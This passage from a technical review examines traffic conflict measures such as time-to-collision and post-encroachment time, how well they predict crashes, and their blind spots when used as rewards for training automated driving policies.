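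Cavadas and colleagues had the advantage of a driving simulator, where people can crash. A hundred drivers overtook other cars on simulated two-lane roads, completing 1,287 passes and having nine head-on collisions. In another 463 passes, the TTC to the oncoming vehicle was under 1.5 seconds at the end of the manoeuvre. The observed chance of a collision in these critical passes was therefore 9 in 472, or 1.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent. The team left the collisions out of the data for the fit. The parameters of the simplest model, from earlier work by Farah and Azevedo, imply a chance of 1.8 per cent. (This reads the scale as 0.383, because the printed value of 0.0383 would make a collision impossible.)

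That is a close match, and one of the few cases where the conflicts and crashes come from the same drivers on the same roads. But the extrapolation was easy, because about one critical pass in 50 ended in a crash. On real roads the figure is more like one in thousands, so the curve has to extend much further beyond the data.

Yue and colleagues studied how the choice of threshold affects the result. They used 11 hours of video from three signalised junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, and measured the PET between vehicles following each other in the through lanes. They compared three ways to set the threshold. The first was to read it from plots. The second was quantile regression, which let the threshold vary with traffic so that it always marked off the most extreme 15 per cent. The third was their own hybrid model, which joins one distribution for ordinary conflicts to a generalised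 Pareto distribution for extreme ones and estimates the threshold where they join together with the model's other parameters. The table gives rear-end crashes per year, with 95 per cent intervals for the estimates in brackets.

| Method | 72 Avenue and 128 Street | 72 Avenue and 132 Street | Fraser Highway and 168 Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, 2013–2015 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Threshold from plots | 23.8 (0.5–390) | 0.2 (0–257) | 357 (25–1,268) |
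| Quantile regression | 44.1 (10–174) | 6.5 (0–67) | 199 (47–648) |
| Hybrid, lognormal | 5.3 (0–52) | 0.0 (0–2.1) | 3.5 (0–38) |
| Hybrid, gamma | 13.2 (0.1–108) | 2.7 (0–27) | 131 (3–578) |

The usual method, which chooses the threshold from plots, gave an estimate for Fraser Highway that was more than a hundred times too high. The lognormal hybrid fitted the conflict data best of the five hybrids tested, and its estimates were close at all three junctions. However, its interval for the first junction runs from 0 to 52 crashes a year, which is too wide to help a road authority make decisions. The quality of the fit was a poor guide to the accuracy of the crash estimate. The gamma hybrid had the second-best fit but overestimated the crashes at Fraser Highway about fortyfold, while a hybrid based on the normal distribution fitted much worse but gave good estimates (6.0, 0.0 and 3.7).

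The lognormal hybrid also classed over half of all the conflicts as extreme, whereas Pickands's result concerns only the far tail of a distribution. The hybrid's success at three junctions may be partly luck, and it needs to be tested on junctions that weren't used to choose the model.

### Conflicts from learned drivers

The most recent comparison, from June 2026, replaces filmed traffic with simulated drivers trained on recordings of human drivers. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) modelled five signalised junctions in Leeds. They simulated one hour at each junction five times with the Wiedemann model, a conventional set of driving rules, and five times with Control-ITRA, which the company Inverted AI trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They then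 extrapolated from the minimum TTCs and compared the results with the crashes police recorded between 2021 and 2023.

The rule-based drivers gave no usable estimates. Their TTCs clustered around a few values instead of forming a smooth tail, so most of the fits were invalid and the rest predicted no crashes. Another rule-based model did no better. Earlier researchers had obtained reasonable predictions from the Wiedemann model, but only after adjusting it to recordings from the same junctions. That is impossible for a junction that hasn't been built yet, so Liu and colleagues used the model's default settings.

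The learned drivers did better. When the team fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the five predictions, the average was within the 95 per cent interval of the crash record at all five junctions. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, the prediction was within the interval at three. Pooling should make the fit more reliable because it uses more data, but at one junction it changed the prediction from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, the same fragility as in the invented example.

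The crash records were also too sparse for a demanding test. The five junctions had only 17 crashes in three years, and the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have been right for all five. Guessing one crash a year for every junction gives a mean error of 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the separate fits and 0.56 for the pooled ones. However, such a guess requires some knowledge of how often Leeds junctions have crashes, and the extrapolation does not.

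The last step of the calculation has a more serious problem. The published formula multiplies the chance of a crash by the hours in a year and divides by the hours simulated, but it leaves out the number of conflicts. The reported parameters give predictions of roughly the published size only if that number is left out. The fitted distribution describes a single conflict, so the formula in effect assumes one extreme conflict per simulation period. A usable fit needs at least dozens of conflicts, and multiplying by their number would put most of the predictions from the separate fits far above the crash record. The agreement between the published predictions and the crash record is therefore weak evidence for the method.

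The same simulations allow a stricter test, which Liu and colleagues did not set out to run. Extrapolating from simulated drivers' conflicts should predict how often those drivers crash. The learned drivers had no collisions at three of the junctions and one at a fourth, but they had 27 in five hours at the fifth, a rate of 47,304 a year. The extrapolation for that junction gave 4.25 crashes a year from the separate fits and 2.11 from the pooled one. Even if the missing number of conflicts were a hundred, these estimates would be about a hundred times too low.

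Liu and colleagues attribute these unrealistic crashes to the training data, which contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. If so, the model learned to come close to other vehicles as people do, but its collisions arose in some other way. A learned driving policy can therefore produce humanlike conflicts that do not indicate its own crash rate.

### Tarko's failure-caused conflicts

A low PET often involves no danger, as the video reviewers in Pennsylvania found. Songchitruksa and Tarko had the same problem at congested junctions, where queues backed up into the crossing. Vehicles crept through one another's paths, and the resulting short PETs made the junction look more dangerous than it was. Removing all of these events would have made a congested junction look safe, so Songchitruksa and Tarko filtered out only some of the slowest crossings. They acknowledged that there was no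 definite rule for how many to remove.

Tarko later argued that this practical difficulty was also a problem in principle. Many drivers follow closely or accept a small gap on purpose, while paying attention and ready to brake. Such events show what drivers are comfortable with, and even a large number of them does not form a series that leads to a crash. A crash begins when something goes wrong, such as a driver failing to notice that the car ahead has stopped. On this view, only conflicts that begin with a failure belong to the same range of events as crashes, so only those should be used in the extrapolation.

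In Tarko (2022), in *Estimating the Conflict-Crash Relationship*, a failure-caused conflict is one in which the TTC falls below a short threshold and the driver then brakes unusually hard and abruptly. The amount by which TTC falls below the threshold is called the response delay. If the threshold is 1.3 seconds and the driver's reaction stops the TTC from falling at 0.9 seconds, the delay is 0.4 seconds. A delay longer than 1.3 seconds would have meant a crash. The expected number of crashes is then the number of failure-caused conflicts, n, multiplied by the chance of such a delay:

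expected crashes = n × (1 + θτ)^(−k)

This is the tail of the Lomax distribution, with parameters θ and k. It can be derived by assuming that, in any one situation, a driver who has not yet noticed a hazard has a constant chance per moment of noticing it, which makes the delays exponentially distributed. That chance differs between drivers and situations, and if it follows a gamma distribution, the delays overall follow a Lomax distribution.

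Tarko's example, based on young male drivers, has a k of 7.82 and a θ of 0.77 per second. With a threshold of 1.3 seconds, this gives 0.44 crashes per 100 conflicts. The underlying data came from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars. From these data, Tarko and Lizarazo estimated 1,086 rear-end crashes per 100 million miles of car-following for young men and 137 for mature women. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports that the expected number of crashes in SHRP2 was close to the reported number once the conflicts had been properly identified. The estimate also levelled off as the threshold became stricter, as it should if the remaining events all lie on the path to a crash.

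The Lomax distribution is a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter of 1/k, about 0.13 in this example. Its tail has no upper limit, so it always allows for a crash. The fits to the Surrey junctions and to the learned drivers in Leeds all had negative shape parameters, which imply a limit to how close vehicles come. This is possibly because those samples included deliberate close driving, and people who choose a small gap do not let it close completely. If so, mixing deliberate and unintended close driving distorts the shape parameter, to which the crash estimate is most sensitive.

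Tarko's method has its own estimation problems. When Tarko tried to estimate θ and k together, many pairs of values fitted the data equally well but gave considerably different crash probabilities. The practical solution is to fix θ at one divided by the threshold, which simplifies the formula for the probability of a crash to 2^(−k). Raising k by one then only halves the estimate, but this stability comes partly from the assumed value of θ, which the data cannot confirm. Tarko tested the assumption on 200 simulated samples of 100 conflicts each, trying eleven values of θ. The 90 per cent interval for the number of crashes contained the true value every time, and a wrong θ affected the estimates less than chance variation between samples, which was large.

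The definition also depends on distinguishing a failure from a choice. The Purdue dissertation does this by examining the vehicle's forward and sideways acceleration, including braking. That seems reasonable for human drivers, who tend to brake abruptly when surprised. An automated vehicle may brake hard routinely, or brake smoothly after detecting an obstacle dangerously late, so its signs of failure would have to be worked out separately.

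### Small gaps and missed obstacles

Suppose a trained policy merges into gaps that bring the TTC down to between 1.1 and 1.3 seconds, and controls this precisely. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, every merge counts as a conflict, so a simple count makes the policy look dangerous. An extreme value fit may instead put the chance of a crash at zero, because the values stop abruptly at 1.1 seconds and the fitted tail stops there too. Both results reflect the gap that the policy was trained to accept, and don't measure how often it misjudges another vehicle or what happens when it does.

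The small gaps still matter because they leave less time to recover from a failure. In Tarko's example, the response delay exceeds 1.3 seconds in one failure in 227. If the policy's delays followed the same distribution but its small gaps left only 0.8 seconds to respond, one failure in 43 would end in a crash. With the same number of failures, its crash rate would be about five times as high as if it had 1.3 seconds to respond. Estimating that rate requires data on the failures and on the time available when they occur, but the deliberate merges provide data only on the time available.

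A policy can also keep generous gaps yet occasionally fail to see an obstacle. Suppose it normally keeps TTC above 3 seconds but misses one obstacle in 100,000 and drives into it without braking. Its record would contain only comfortable encounters and, very rarely, a crash. In a test with 50,000 obstacles, there is a 61 per cent chance that it misses none. In that case, an analyst would have no extreme conflicts to fit and would probably conclude that the policy almost never crashes. A longer test would reveal the danger only when the policy hit something, because comfortable encounters contain no information about the misses.

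Tarko's approach does not solve this, although it explicitly covers perception errors by machines as well as by people. It works when failures vary in severity, for instance when rain often makes a camera detect pedestrians a little late and occasionally very late. The many small delays then indicate how often to expect a fatal one. A system that detects an obstacle either in time or not at all produces no small delays, so its crash rate can't be extrapolated from its conflicts.

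## Testing whether a measure warns before a crash

A policy in training receives a reward many times a second, so a conflict measure used in that reward has to separate dangerous moments from harmless ones. Conflict and crash totals for a junction can't show whether it does, because a junction could have many of both even if the measure stayed at ordinary values in the seconds before each crash. To check this, researchers need recordings of individual crashes, so they can see whether the measure changes before the impact but not during ordinary driving.

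### Misses, false alarms and warning time

The test needs two kinds of recording: dangerous events, meaning crashes and near-crashes, and safe periods of ordinary driving. Researchers calculate the measure at each instant, typically every tenth of a second, and count an alarm when it passes a threshold. Two error rates follow:

miss rate = dangerous events without an alarm / all dangerous events

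false-alarm rate = safe periods with an alarm / all safe periods

A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate, so results at one threshold are weak evidence of how good the measure is. Researchers vary the threshold across its whole range and plot the share of events detected against the false-alarm rate. If one measure's curve lies above another's everywhere, it detects more events at the same false-alarm rate and is the better measure. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

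An alarm also has to come early enough. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, define the warning time as the interval from the start of the last alarm to the impact or, in a near-crash, to the moment when the road users were closest. They regard 1.5 seconds as a useful minimum because people typically need 1 to 1.3 seconds to respond to an obstacle.

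In a warning system, a false alarm annoys the driver. In a reward, it penalises harmless driving, and a miss leaves dangerous driving unpenalised.

### Recordings from instrumented cars

The recordings come mostly from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors to record people's everyday driving. The 100-Car study covered about 2 million miles in a year. SHRP2, the larger American study that Tarko used, followed more than 3,300 vehicles in six states from 2010 to 2013. Its analysts identified 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes, and sampled ordinary driving for comparison. They defined a crash as any contact that measurably transferred energy, including minor bumps, or any unplanned departure from the road.

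Crashes are scarce even in studies of this size, and many recordings lack the data needed to calculate a measure. Jiao and colleagues could use only 110 crashes, alongside 2,481 near-crashes. A measure could miss all the crashes and still detect 96 per cent of the combined events. The value of the test therefore depends on whether near-crashes resemble crashes.

### The dispute over near-crashes

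The 100-Car study defined a near-crash as an event where someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. People who use near-crashes in place of crashes often picture a pyramid, with many mild conflicts at the base, fewer near-crashes in the middle and a few crashes at the top. Davis and colleagues report that the 100-Car data supported this pattern. If the levels differ only in severity, a measure that warns before near-crashes should also warn before crashes.

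However, the pattern of frequencies does not prove that the events have the same causes. Campbell and colleagues, who introduced extreme value methods to road safety, warned that crashes and normal driving may come from different populations. When they extrapolated from ordinary car-following, using TTC and two other measures, they estimated a crash probability of zero. This objection applies less to near-crashes than to ordinary conflicts, because a violent evasive manoeuvre suggests that something went wrong, as in Tarko's failure-caused conflicts. But an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody reacts, and nobody did in the three collisions filmed in Malmö. The data may therefore miss drivers who look away and avoid a crash by luck.

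Davis and colleagues used video of rear-end crashes on a congested freeway to compare drivers who crashed with drivers who stopped in time. Those who stopped had braked only slightly harder than necessary. One slowed at 5.3 m/s² when about 5.2 would have been enough. The three drivers who crashed had generally braked harder than those who stopped, but they needed to brake even harder to avoid crashing. This suggests that they crashed because their situations required harder braking, rather than because they braked less than others did in similar situations.

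The successful stops also varied greatly in risk. For five of them, Davis and colleagues estimated the chance of a crash if the following driver had braked like participants in an earlier surprise-braking experiment. It was about zero for three, 0.4 per cent for the fourth and 13.8 per cent for the fifth, so one event accounted for nearly all the risk. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that near-crashes are most informative when they demand about as much braking as drivers can manage. Even those provide little information about crashes in which nobody reacts.

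### A measure learned from ordinary driving

A fixed threshold treats the same value as equally dangerous in every situation. In *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) point out that a TTC of 3 seconds could be dangerous on a fast motorway but harmless when two drivers cooperate in a lane change. A PET of 2 seconds may be risky for cars whose paths cross but is common among cyclists. They instead compare the space between two road users with the space people usually leave in the same circumstances.

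The 2025 version uses a neural network that takes the road users' speeds, sizes and directions and predicts the distribution of spacings in comparable encounters. If p is the share of those encounters with more space than the present one, then

risk score = log₁₀(ln 0.5 / ln p)

The score is the base-10 logarithm of the number of comparable encounters needed for the present spacing to have an even chance of being the smallest. If 1 per cent of encounters are closer, that number is 69 and the score is 1.8. If 0.1 per cent are closer, the number is 693 and the score is 2.8. For one version, the team set the alarm at 2.52, which means that about one encounter in 480 is closer. The network needs no crash data for training, but the method assumes that less space always means more risk in the same circumstances. It also does not account for how severe a crash would be.

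Jiao and colleagues compared this measure with four formulas that cover sideways as well as forward motion. One is a two-dimensional version of TTC. Anticipated collision time divides the shortest distance between the road users by the rate at which it shrinks. Time advantage is a predicted PET, and the Emergency Index describes how intense an evasive action would have to be. They did not test required deceleration (DRAC), although the Emergency Index is related to it.

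The test set had 2,591 dangerous events and 3,777 safe periods. The version of the learned measure in the table was trained only on lane changes on German motorways, so the American recordings tested whether it works elsewhere. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The warning times are for each measure's best overall threshold.

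| Measure | False-alarm rate with 80% of events detected | False-alarm rate with 90% detected | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned measure | 7% | 14% | 2.6 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 10% | 16% | 2.8 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 9% | 30% | 2.8 s |
| Time advantage | 19% | 35% | 1.7 s |
| Emergency Index | 23% | 53% | 2.3 s |

TTC did nearly as well as the learned measure at detecting the easiest 80 per cent of events, and its warnings came slightly earlier. But raising its detection rate to 90 per cent more than tripled its false alarms. Anticipated collision time, a simple division, stayed within three percentage points of a network with 773,286 parameters at both detection rates, though it fell further behind when the threshold was set to detect nearly all events.

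More than two thirds of the events were rear-end conflicts, so the overall scores mostly describe car-following. For each conflict type, the next table gives the average false-alarm rate across thresholds that detect between 80 and 100 per cent of events. A value of 100 per cent means that even a threshold that detects only 80 per cent of events would raise an alarm in every safe period.

| Type of event (number) | Learned measure | Anticipated collision time | Two-dimensional TTC | Time advantage | Emergency Index |
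|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end (1,787) | 7% | 15% | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| Adjacent lane (611) | 31% | 47% | 68% | 62% | 78% |
| Crossing or turning (93) | 40% | 65% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Merging (29) | 21% | 48% | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal (31) | 62% | 93% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The learned measure had the fewest false alarms for every type of event, but this version also used weather, road conditions and the previous 2.5 seconds of movement, which the formulas did not. Its lead on rear-end events depends on how the test is scored. The Emergency Index had a larger area under the whole precision-recall curve (0.911 against 0.858), which also covers stricter thresholds, so a simple formula is a defensible choice for car-following. None of the measures was reliable for pedestrians and cyclists, and 31 events are too few to rank them with confidence.

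The choice of events probably makes all the measures look better than they are. SHRP2 does not record which nearby road user was the source of danger, so Jiao and colleagues identified it by counting each measure's result as a vote. They kept an event only if one road user received more than a third of the votes and fewer than a third went against it. This reduced 4,875 usable events to 2,591. Events in which most measures found no danger, or disagreed about its source, tended to drop out, so the true miss rates are probably higher. At least eight of the measures used in the vote were versions of the learned measure and only four were older formulas, which may also have favoured the learned measure.

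The false-alarm rates would also mean frequent alarms in continuous driving, because they are measured per safe period, and a safe period lasted at most five seconds. An hour contains 720 five-second periods, so at a rate of 7 per cent, a car that always had one other vehicle nearby would get about 50 false alarms an hour. Real emergencies are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. A reward with the same threshold would mostly penalise ordinary driving, although a penalty that grows with the score could keep most of those penalties small.

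In July 2026, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, challenged the idea behind the learned measure. They argue that an unusual spacing may be safe and a common one dangerous. Their own network learns from pairs of moments, one of which they assume to be riskier. In a sequence that leads to a crash or near-crash, the later moment counts as riskier. A moment from such a sequence also counts as riskier than one from ordinary driving, and a moment with a smaller gap or higher closing speed as riskier than the same moment without the change. Training raises the riskier moment's score R above the other's, using the model

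P(A is riskier than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

They tested their score on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study. When each measure detected at least 90 per cent of the dangerous sequences, precision was 99.4 per cent for their score, 98.1 for time advantage, 97.3 for the Emergency Index, 97.2 for Jiao and colleagues' measure and 65.4 for two-dimensional TTC. With so few safe sequences, the gap between 98.1 and 97.2 is about two false alarms. Time advantage was among the best measures here but one of the weaker ones on SHRP2, so the ranking depends heavily on the recordings and on how researchers select the safe periods.

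The new score gave the earliest warnings, 4.3 seconds on average against 3.5 for the next best, but it had the advantage of being the only measure that had learned from other labelled events in the same study. Li and colleagues report that it again did better than the older measures when they repeated the test on SHRP2 crashes kept out of training, a test that does not depend on near-crashes resembling crashes.

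### Replaying a drive to find the point of no return

A researcher with a complete log of a drive can test a measure without human labels by calculating when a crash became unavoidable. Yan, Feng and colleagues, in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, developed such a test at the University of Michigan with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. At each moment of the drive, a program takes the paths that the other vehicles went on to follow and searches for a path that would have kept the car clear of them. If there is none, a collision is unavoidable. A measure passes if it raises an alarm no later than the first such moment and does not raise too many at other times. The method assumes that the other drivers would have followed the same paths whatever the car did, which is reasonable only over a short time.

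The team used it to compare TTC with two measures that account for evasive maneuvers. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and heading, and calculates how hard the car would have to brake or swerve. MPrISM assumes that another vehicle tries to cause a collision while the car does its best to avoid one. The alarm thresholds were 1 second for TTC and MPrISM, and 8 m/s² for the PEGASUS metric.

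| Simulated scenario | TTC | PEGASUS metric | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, no crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another car cuts in, crash | Miss | Miss | Alarm in time |
| Both cars move into the same lane, crash | Miss | Miss | Miss |

The errors come from what each measure assumes about the other car's movement and shape. MPrISM assumes the worst, which helped with an aggressive cut-in but produced a false alarm during normal overtaking. The team chose three scenarios where the measures might fail and ran one example of each, so the table demonstrates the method but can't provide error rates. The simulation also assumed perfect perception.

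An alarm at the point of no return is too late to prevent the crash, and Yan and colleagues recommend that a full evaluation also require alarms somewhat earlier. Similarly, if a reward penalizes conflicts only once a crash is certain, that penalty adds little to the penalty for the crash itself.

### Warning times in generated scenarios

Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, tested a measure based on escape routes, the paths a car could take over the next few seconds without hitting anything. Their Safety-Threat Indicator (STI) is the share of those routes that other vehicles block:

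STI = (routes on an empty road − routes in the present traffic) / routes on an empty road

The measure is 0 when other vehicles block none of the car's escape routes and 1 when the car has no way out. It was tested in the CARLA simulator on 4,810 scenarios of five types, based on common American crash types. The car was driven by an existing system, the Learning by Cheating agent, and crashed in 1,577 of them. The warning time is how long a measure had continuously indicated some risk before the crash.

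| Scenario | Crashes | STI | TTC | Distance to the nearest vehicle in the car's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from behind overtakes and cuts in | 519 of 1,000 | 2.9 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Car ahead in the next lane cuts in | 170 of 1,000 | 8.4 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Car ahead slows to a stop | 118 of 1,000 | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Another car hits from behind | 770 of 1,000 | 1.2 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
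| Two cars ahead collide | 0 of 810 | – | – | – |

The simple measures gave more warning than STI when the car ahead slowed down, but in almost all the other crashes they would not have taken the other vehicle into account in time. This agrees with the SHRP2 results, in which TTC was most useful for rear-end conflicts. Cui and colleagues emphasise averages of 3.7 seconds for STI and 0.8 seconds for TTC, which give equal weight to each of the four types with crashes.

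The test favors STI in two ways. First, any value above zero counts as a warning and false alarms aren't penalized, so a measure that always indicated a little risk would score best. In Argoverse, a dataset of real driving, the median STI for all surrounding vehicles was 0.09, which would count as a warning at least half the time. Second, STI was calculated from the other vehicles' actual future paths, whereas TTC used only their present motion. The 8.4 seconds of warning before a cut-in may partly reflect a car in the next lane that was blocking escape routes well before it did anything dangerous.

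There is some evidence that STI distinguishes dangerous scenarios from safe ones. On average, it rose towards a peak at the crash, or fell again if the driver avoided one. When the car ahead slowed down, TTC fell in much the same way whether or not a crash followed.

Cui and colleagues also used STI in a reward. They trained a controller that could override the driving system and brake, rewarding it for low STI and progress and penalizing it for intervening. During training, the program predicted other vehicles' paths from their current speed and rate of turn, without using their actual future paths. The table shows how many of the original crashes each controller prevented.

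| Controller | Cut-in from behind (519 crashes) | Cut-in from ahead (170) | Car ahead slows (118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with STI in the reward | 252 | 167 | 103 |
| Trained without STI | 3 | 3 | 102 |
| Automatic braking based on TTC | 0 | 0 | 108 |

This is stronger evidence for STI than the warning times, because it counts crashes and compares the same controller with and without the measure. STI made a large difference for cut-ins and almost none when the car ahead slowed down, where the TTC rule did slightly better. However, the team trained the controller on one scenario of each type and tested it on variations of the same type. The comparison also leaves out needless braking. STI is also slow to compute, which is another obstacle to using it in a reward. One calculation took 0.61 seconds on average, while Jiao and colleagues' network can score a thousand encounters in 25 milliseconds.

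### Miss rates after training

None of the miss rates or warning times comes from a driver trained on the measure. The people in the 100-Car and SHRP2 recordings were driving normally, the simulated scenarios followed set patterns, and the Learning by Cheating agent had not been trained on STI.

Training a policy on a measure can raise the measure's miss rate even when it makes the policy safer. Suppose a measure warns before 90 of every 100 crashes, and a policy learns to avoid every situation that triggers a warning. If nothing else changes, crashes fall from 100 to 10. But the measure warns before none of those 10, so its miss rate has risen from 10 to 100 per cent, and evaluating the policy with the same measure would show no danger.

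After training with STI, the iPrism controller still left 267 crashes in the 1,000 scenarios where a car cut in from behind. Those crashes could be used to test whether STI still gives as much warning once a controller has been trained with it, but Cui and colleagues calculated warning times only for the original driver.

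## Finding where a measure and the true risk diverge

A conflict measure uses only a few of the factors that determine whether a crash happens. Jiao and colleagues describe every existing measure as a selection of variables plus a hypothesis about what the road users will do next. TTC and DRAC, for example, both use only the gap and the closing speed. A designer can therefore find a measure's blind spots before training a policy, by holding the selected variables fixed and looking for another factor that would make a crash more likely. A reward based on the measure adds no penalty for driving that is dangerous only because of that factor.

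The best place to start is where the formula gives a constant. TTC and DRAC, for example, each give the same value for every follower that is no faster than the car ahead, whether the gap is 100 metres or one metre.

### Two pairs of cars

Two cars drive along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 15 m apart. The closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero. Then the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower does the same one second later.

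1. In that second the leader covers 27 m and the follower 30 m, so the gap shrinks from 15 m to 12 m.
2. The leader has slowed to 24 m/s and the follower is still at 30 m/s, so they are closing at 6 m/s.
3. Both cars now brake equally hard, which keeps the closing speed at 6 m/s. The remaining 12 m last two seconds.
4. The cars collide 3 seconds after the leader began to brake, at a closing speed of 6 m/s.

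In town, a car travelling at 10 m/s is 15 m behind another travelling at 5 m/s. The TTC is 15 / 5 = 3 seconds, but the follower can avoid contact by braking gently, at only 25 / 30 = 0.83 m/s².

| | Motorway pair | Town pair |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of follower and leader | 30 and 30 m/s | 10 and 5 m/s |
| Gap | 15 m | 15 m |
| TTC | infinite | 3 s |
| DRAC | 0 | 0.83 m/s² |
| Headway | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
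| If the leader brakes at 6 m/s²: longest delay that avoids contact | 0.5 s | 0.88 s |
| If the leader brakes at 6 m/s²: closing speed at contact after a 1 s delay | 6 m/s | 3.9 m/s |

The town cars would also collide if the leader braked hard and the follower took a full second to respond, but the town follower has more time to react and would hit more gently. A reward that penalises a TTC of 3 seconds or less ranks the two pairs in the wrong order, because it deducts points from the town follower and none from the motorway follower. It therefore leaves tailgating at matched speed unpunished.

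This situation is not rare. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) applied the same braking rates and delay to aerial recordings of an expressway in Nanjing. The data contain 745,540 frames of one vehicle following another, or about 8.6 hours in total from some 1,000 vehicles. The follower was no faster than the leader in 51.2 per cent of frames, and 7.6 per cent of those frames would have ended in a collision if the leader had braked. Among all frames with a TTC of at least 4 seconds, the figure was 13.6 per cent. These collisions are calculated, and the recordings contain no real crashes to compare them with.

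Laughter's calculation also includes the follower's acceleration, which neither TTC nor DRAC uses. If the motorway follower is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the leader brakes and keeps accelerating through the one-second delay, the cars collide after 2.4 seconds at 8 m/s. TTC and DRAC are the same as before at the moment the leader brakes, so a reward based on them does not discourage a policy from accelerating into a short gap. Laughter tested this in a simulator with a follower that reacts to the car ahead. With gaps of 12 to 20 m and the leader braking at 6 m/s², the share of trials that ended in contact rose from 22 to 60 per cent as the follower's acceleration increased.

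### Headway and delayed braking

The simplest fix is to add a headway term. When both cars have the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide only if the follower's delay is longer than its headway. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) describes a cruise controller that needed this change. In simulations behind recorded human drivers, it never collided and it met a safety criterion based on distance, but it followed too closely at high speed. Its developers rewrote the criterion in terms of headway. They set the minimum at 0.4 seconds, the shortest headway in their driving data, so the motorway pair, with a headway of 0.5 seconds, would still pass.

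Headway leaves out the leader's speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another, has a headway of 2 seconds whether the other car is also doing 20 m/s or is standing still. In the second case, the follower must immediately brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision. A designer can compensate for this by combining several measures, as *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) does with headway, TTC and DRAC. That model uses the inverse of TTC, which is zero when the vehicles are not on a collision course. Zero is easier to compute with than infinity, but every follower that is not closing in still gets the same value.

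Another repair builds the leader's braking into the measure. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, derive conflict measures from explicit assumptions about motion. One of these measures is the gap that remains once both cars have stopped:

stopped gap = g − v_F · t − v_F² / (2b) + v_L² / (2b)

Here g is the current gap, v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, t is the follower's delay and b is the braking rate of both cars. A negative result means a collision. With a delay of one second and braking at 6 m/s², the result is −15 m for the motorway pair and −1.25 m for the town pair, so the measure ranks them correctly. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) uses the same quantity under the name Potential Index for Collision with Urgent Deceleration (PICUD).

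The result depends heavily on the assumed delay and braking rates. With a delay of 0.4 seconds instead of one, the motorway pair would stop 3 m apart. If the follower could brake at only 5 m/s² and the leader at 6, the pair would need a gap of 45 m instead of 30. Laughter tried 27 combinations of these values, and the share of frames with an apparently safe TTC that would end in a collision ranged from 0.3 to 66.4 per cent. A designer who uses such a measure in a reward therefore also chooses how far apart the cars should drive.

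Westhofen and colleagues list a version of DRAC that includes the leader's actual acceleration, but for the motorway pair it still stays at zero until the leader brakes. When the follower responds one second later, the required deceleration is 7.5 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² that the follower applies.

### When someone changes speed or course

The constant-speed forecast also fails when the follower is accelerating. Li and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 6 m/s and accelerating gently towards another about 17 m ahead, which was moving at a steady 5 m/s. TTC was 17.38 seconds, but a forecast that included the acceleration gave 6.22 seconds. The error shrank as the cars came closer, but it was still more than a quarter of a second when 1.5 seconds remained. Modified TTC, which includes acceleration, corrects this error as long as the acceleration stays constant.

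A cut-in is harder to forecast. Suppose a policy drives at 30 m/s past a queue moving at 10 m/s in the next lane. A car in the queue, 20 m ahead, is not in the policy's path, so the TTC is infinite. If that car pulls out, the TTC drops at once to 1 second and the required deceleration jumps to 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage on a dry road. If the policy had been passing at 15 m/s, it would have needed only 0.6 m/s². The passing speed determines whether the cut-in is harmless or causes a crash, but TTC is infinite at both speeds until the other car moves over. The reward therefore does not discourage passing slow traffic at high speed.

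Worst time-to-collision, another measure in Westhofen and colleagues' review, is meant for this problem. It is the shortest time in which road users could collide, given every path each could physically take. But a collision is nearly always possible. If two cars drive side by side with 1.5 m between them and each can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², they could collide in 0.43 seconds. A penalty on low values would apply to almost all overtaking, and a policy could avoid it only by staying away from other traffic.

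At crossings, a forecast of a very narrow miss also gives an infinite TTC. Westhofen and colleagues describe a fix that calculates how close the two road users will come and when. A predicted clearance of 30 cm then counts as dangerous. However, the designer has to decide how to combine a distance with a time, and the forecast is still wrong if either road user changes speed.

A hidden pedestrian is a more basic problem, because every measure for a pair of road users requires both of their positions. Suppose a policy drives at 50 km/h past a parked van, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it 12 m ahead. Even if the policy responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. At 30 km/h it would have stopped with more than 4 m to spare. Yet the policy receives no penalty at either speed until the pedestrian appears.

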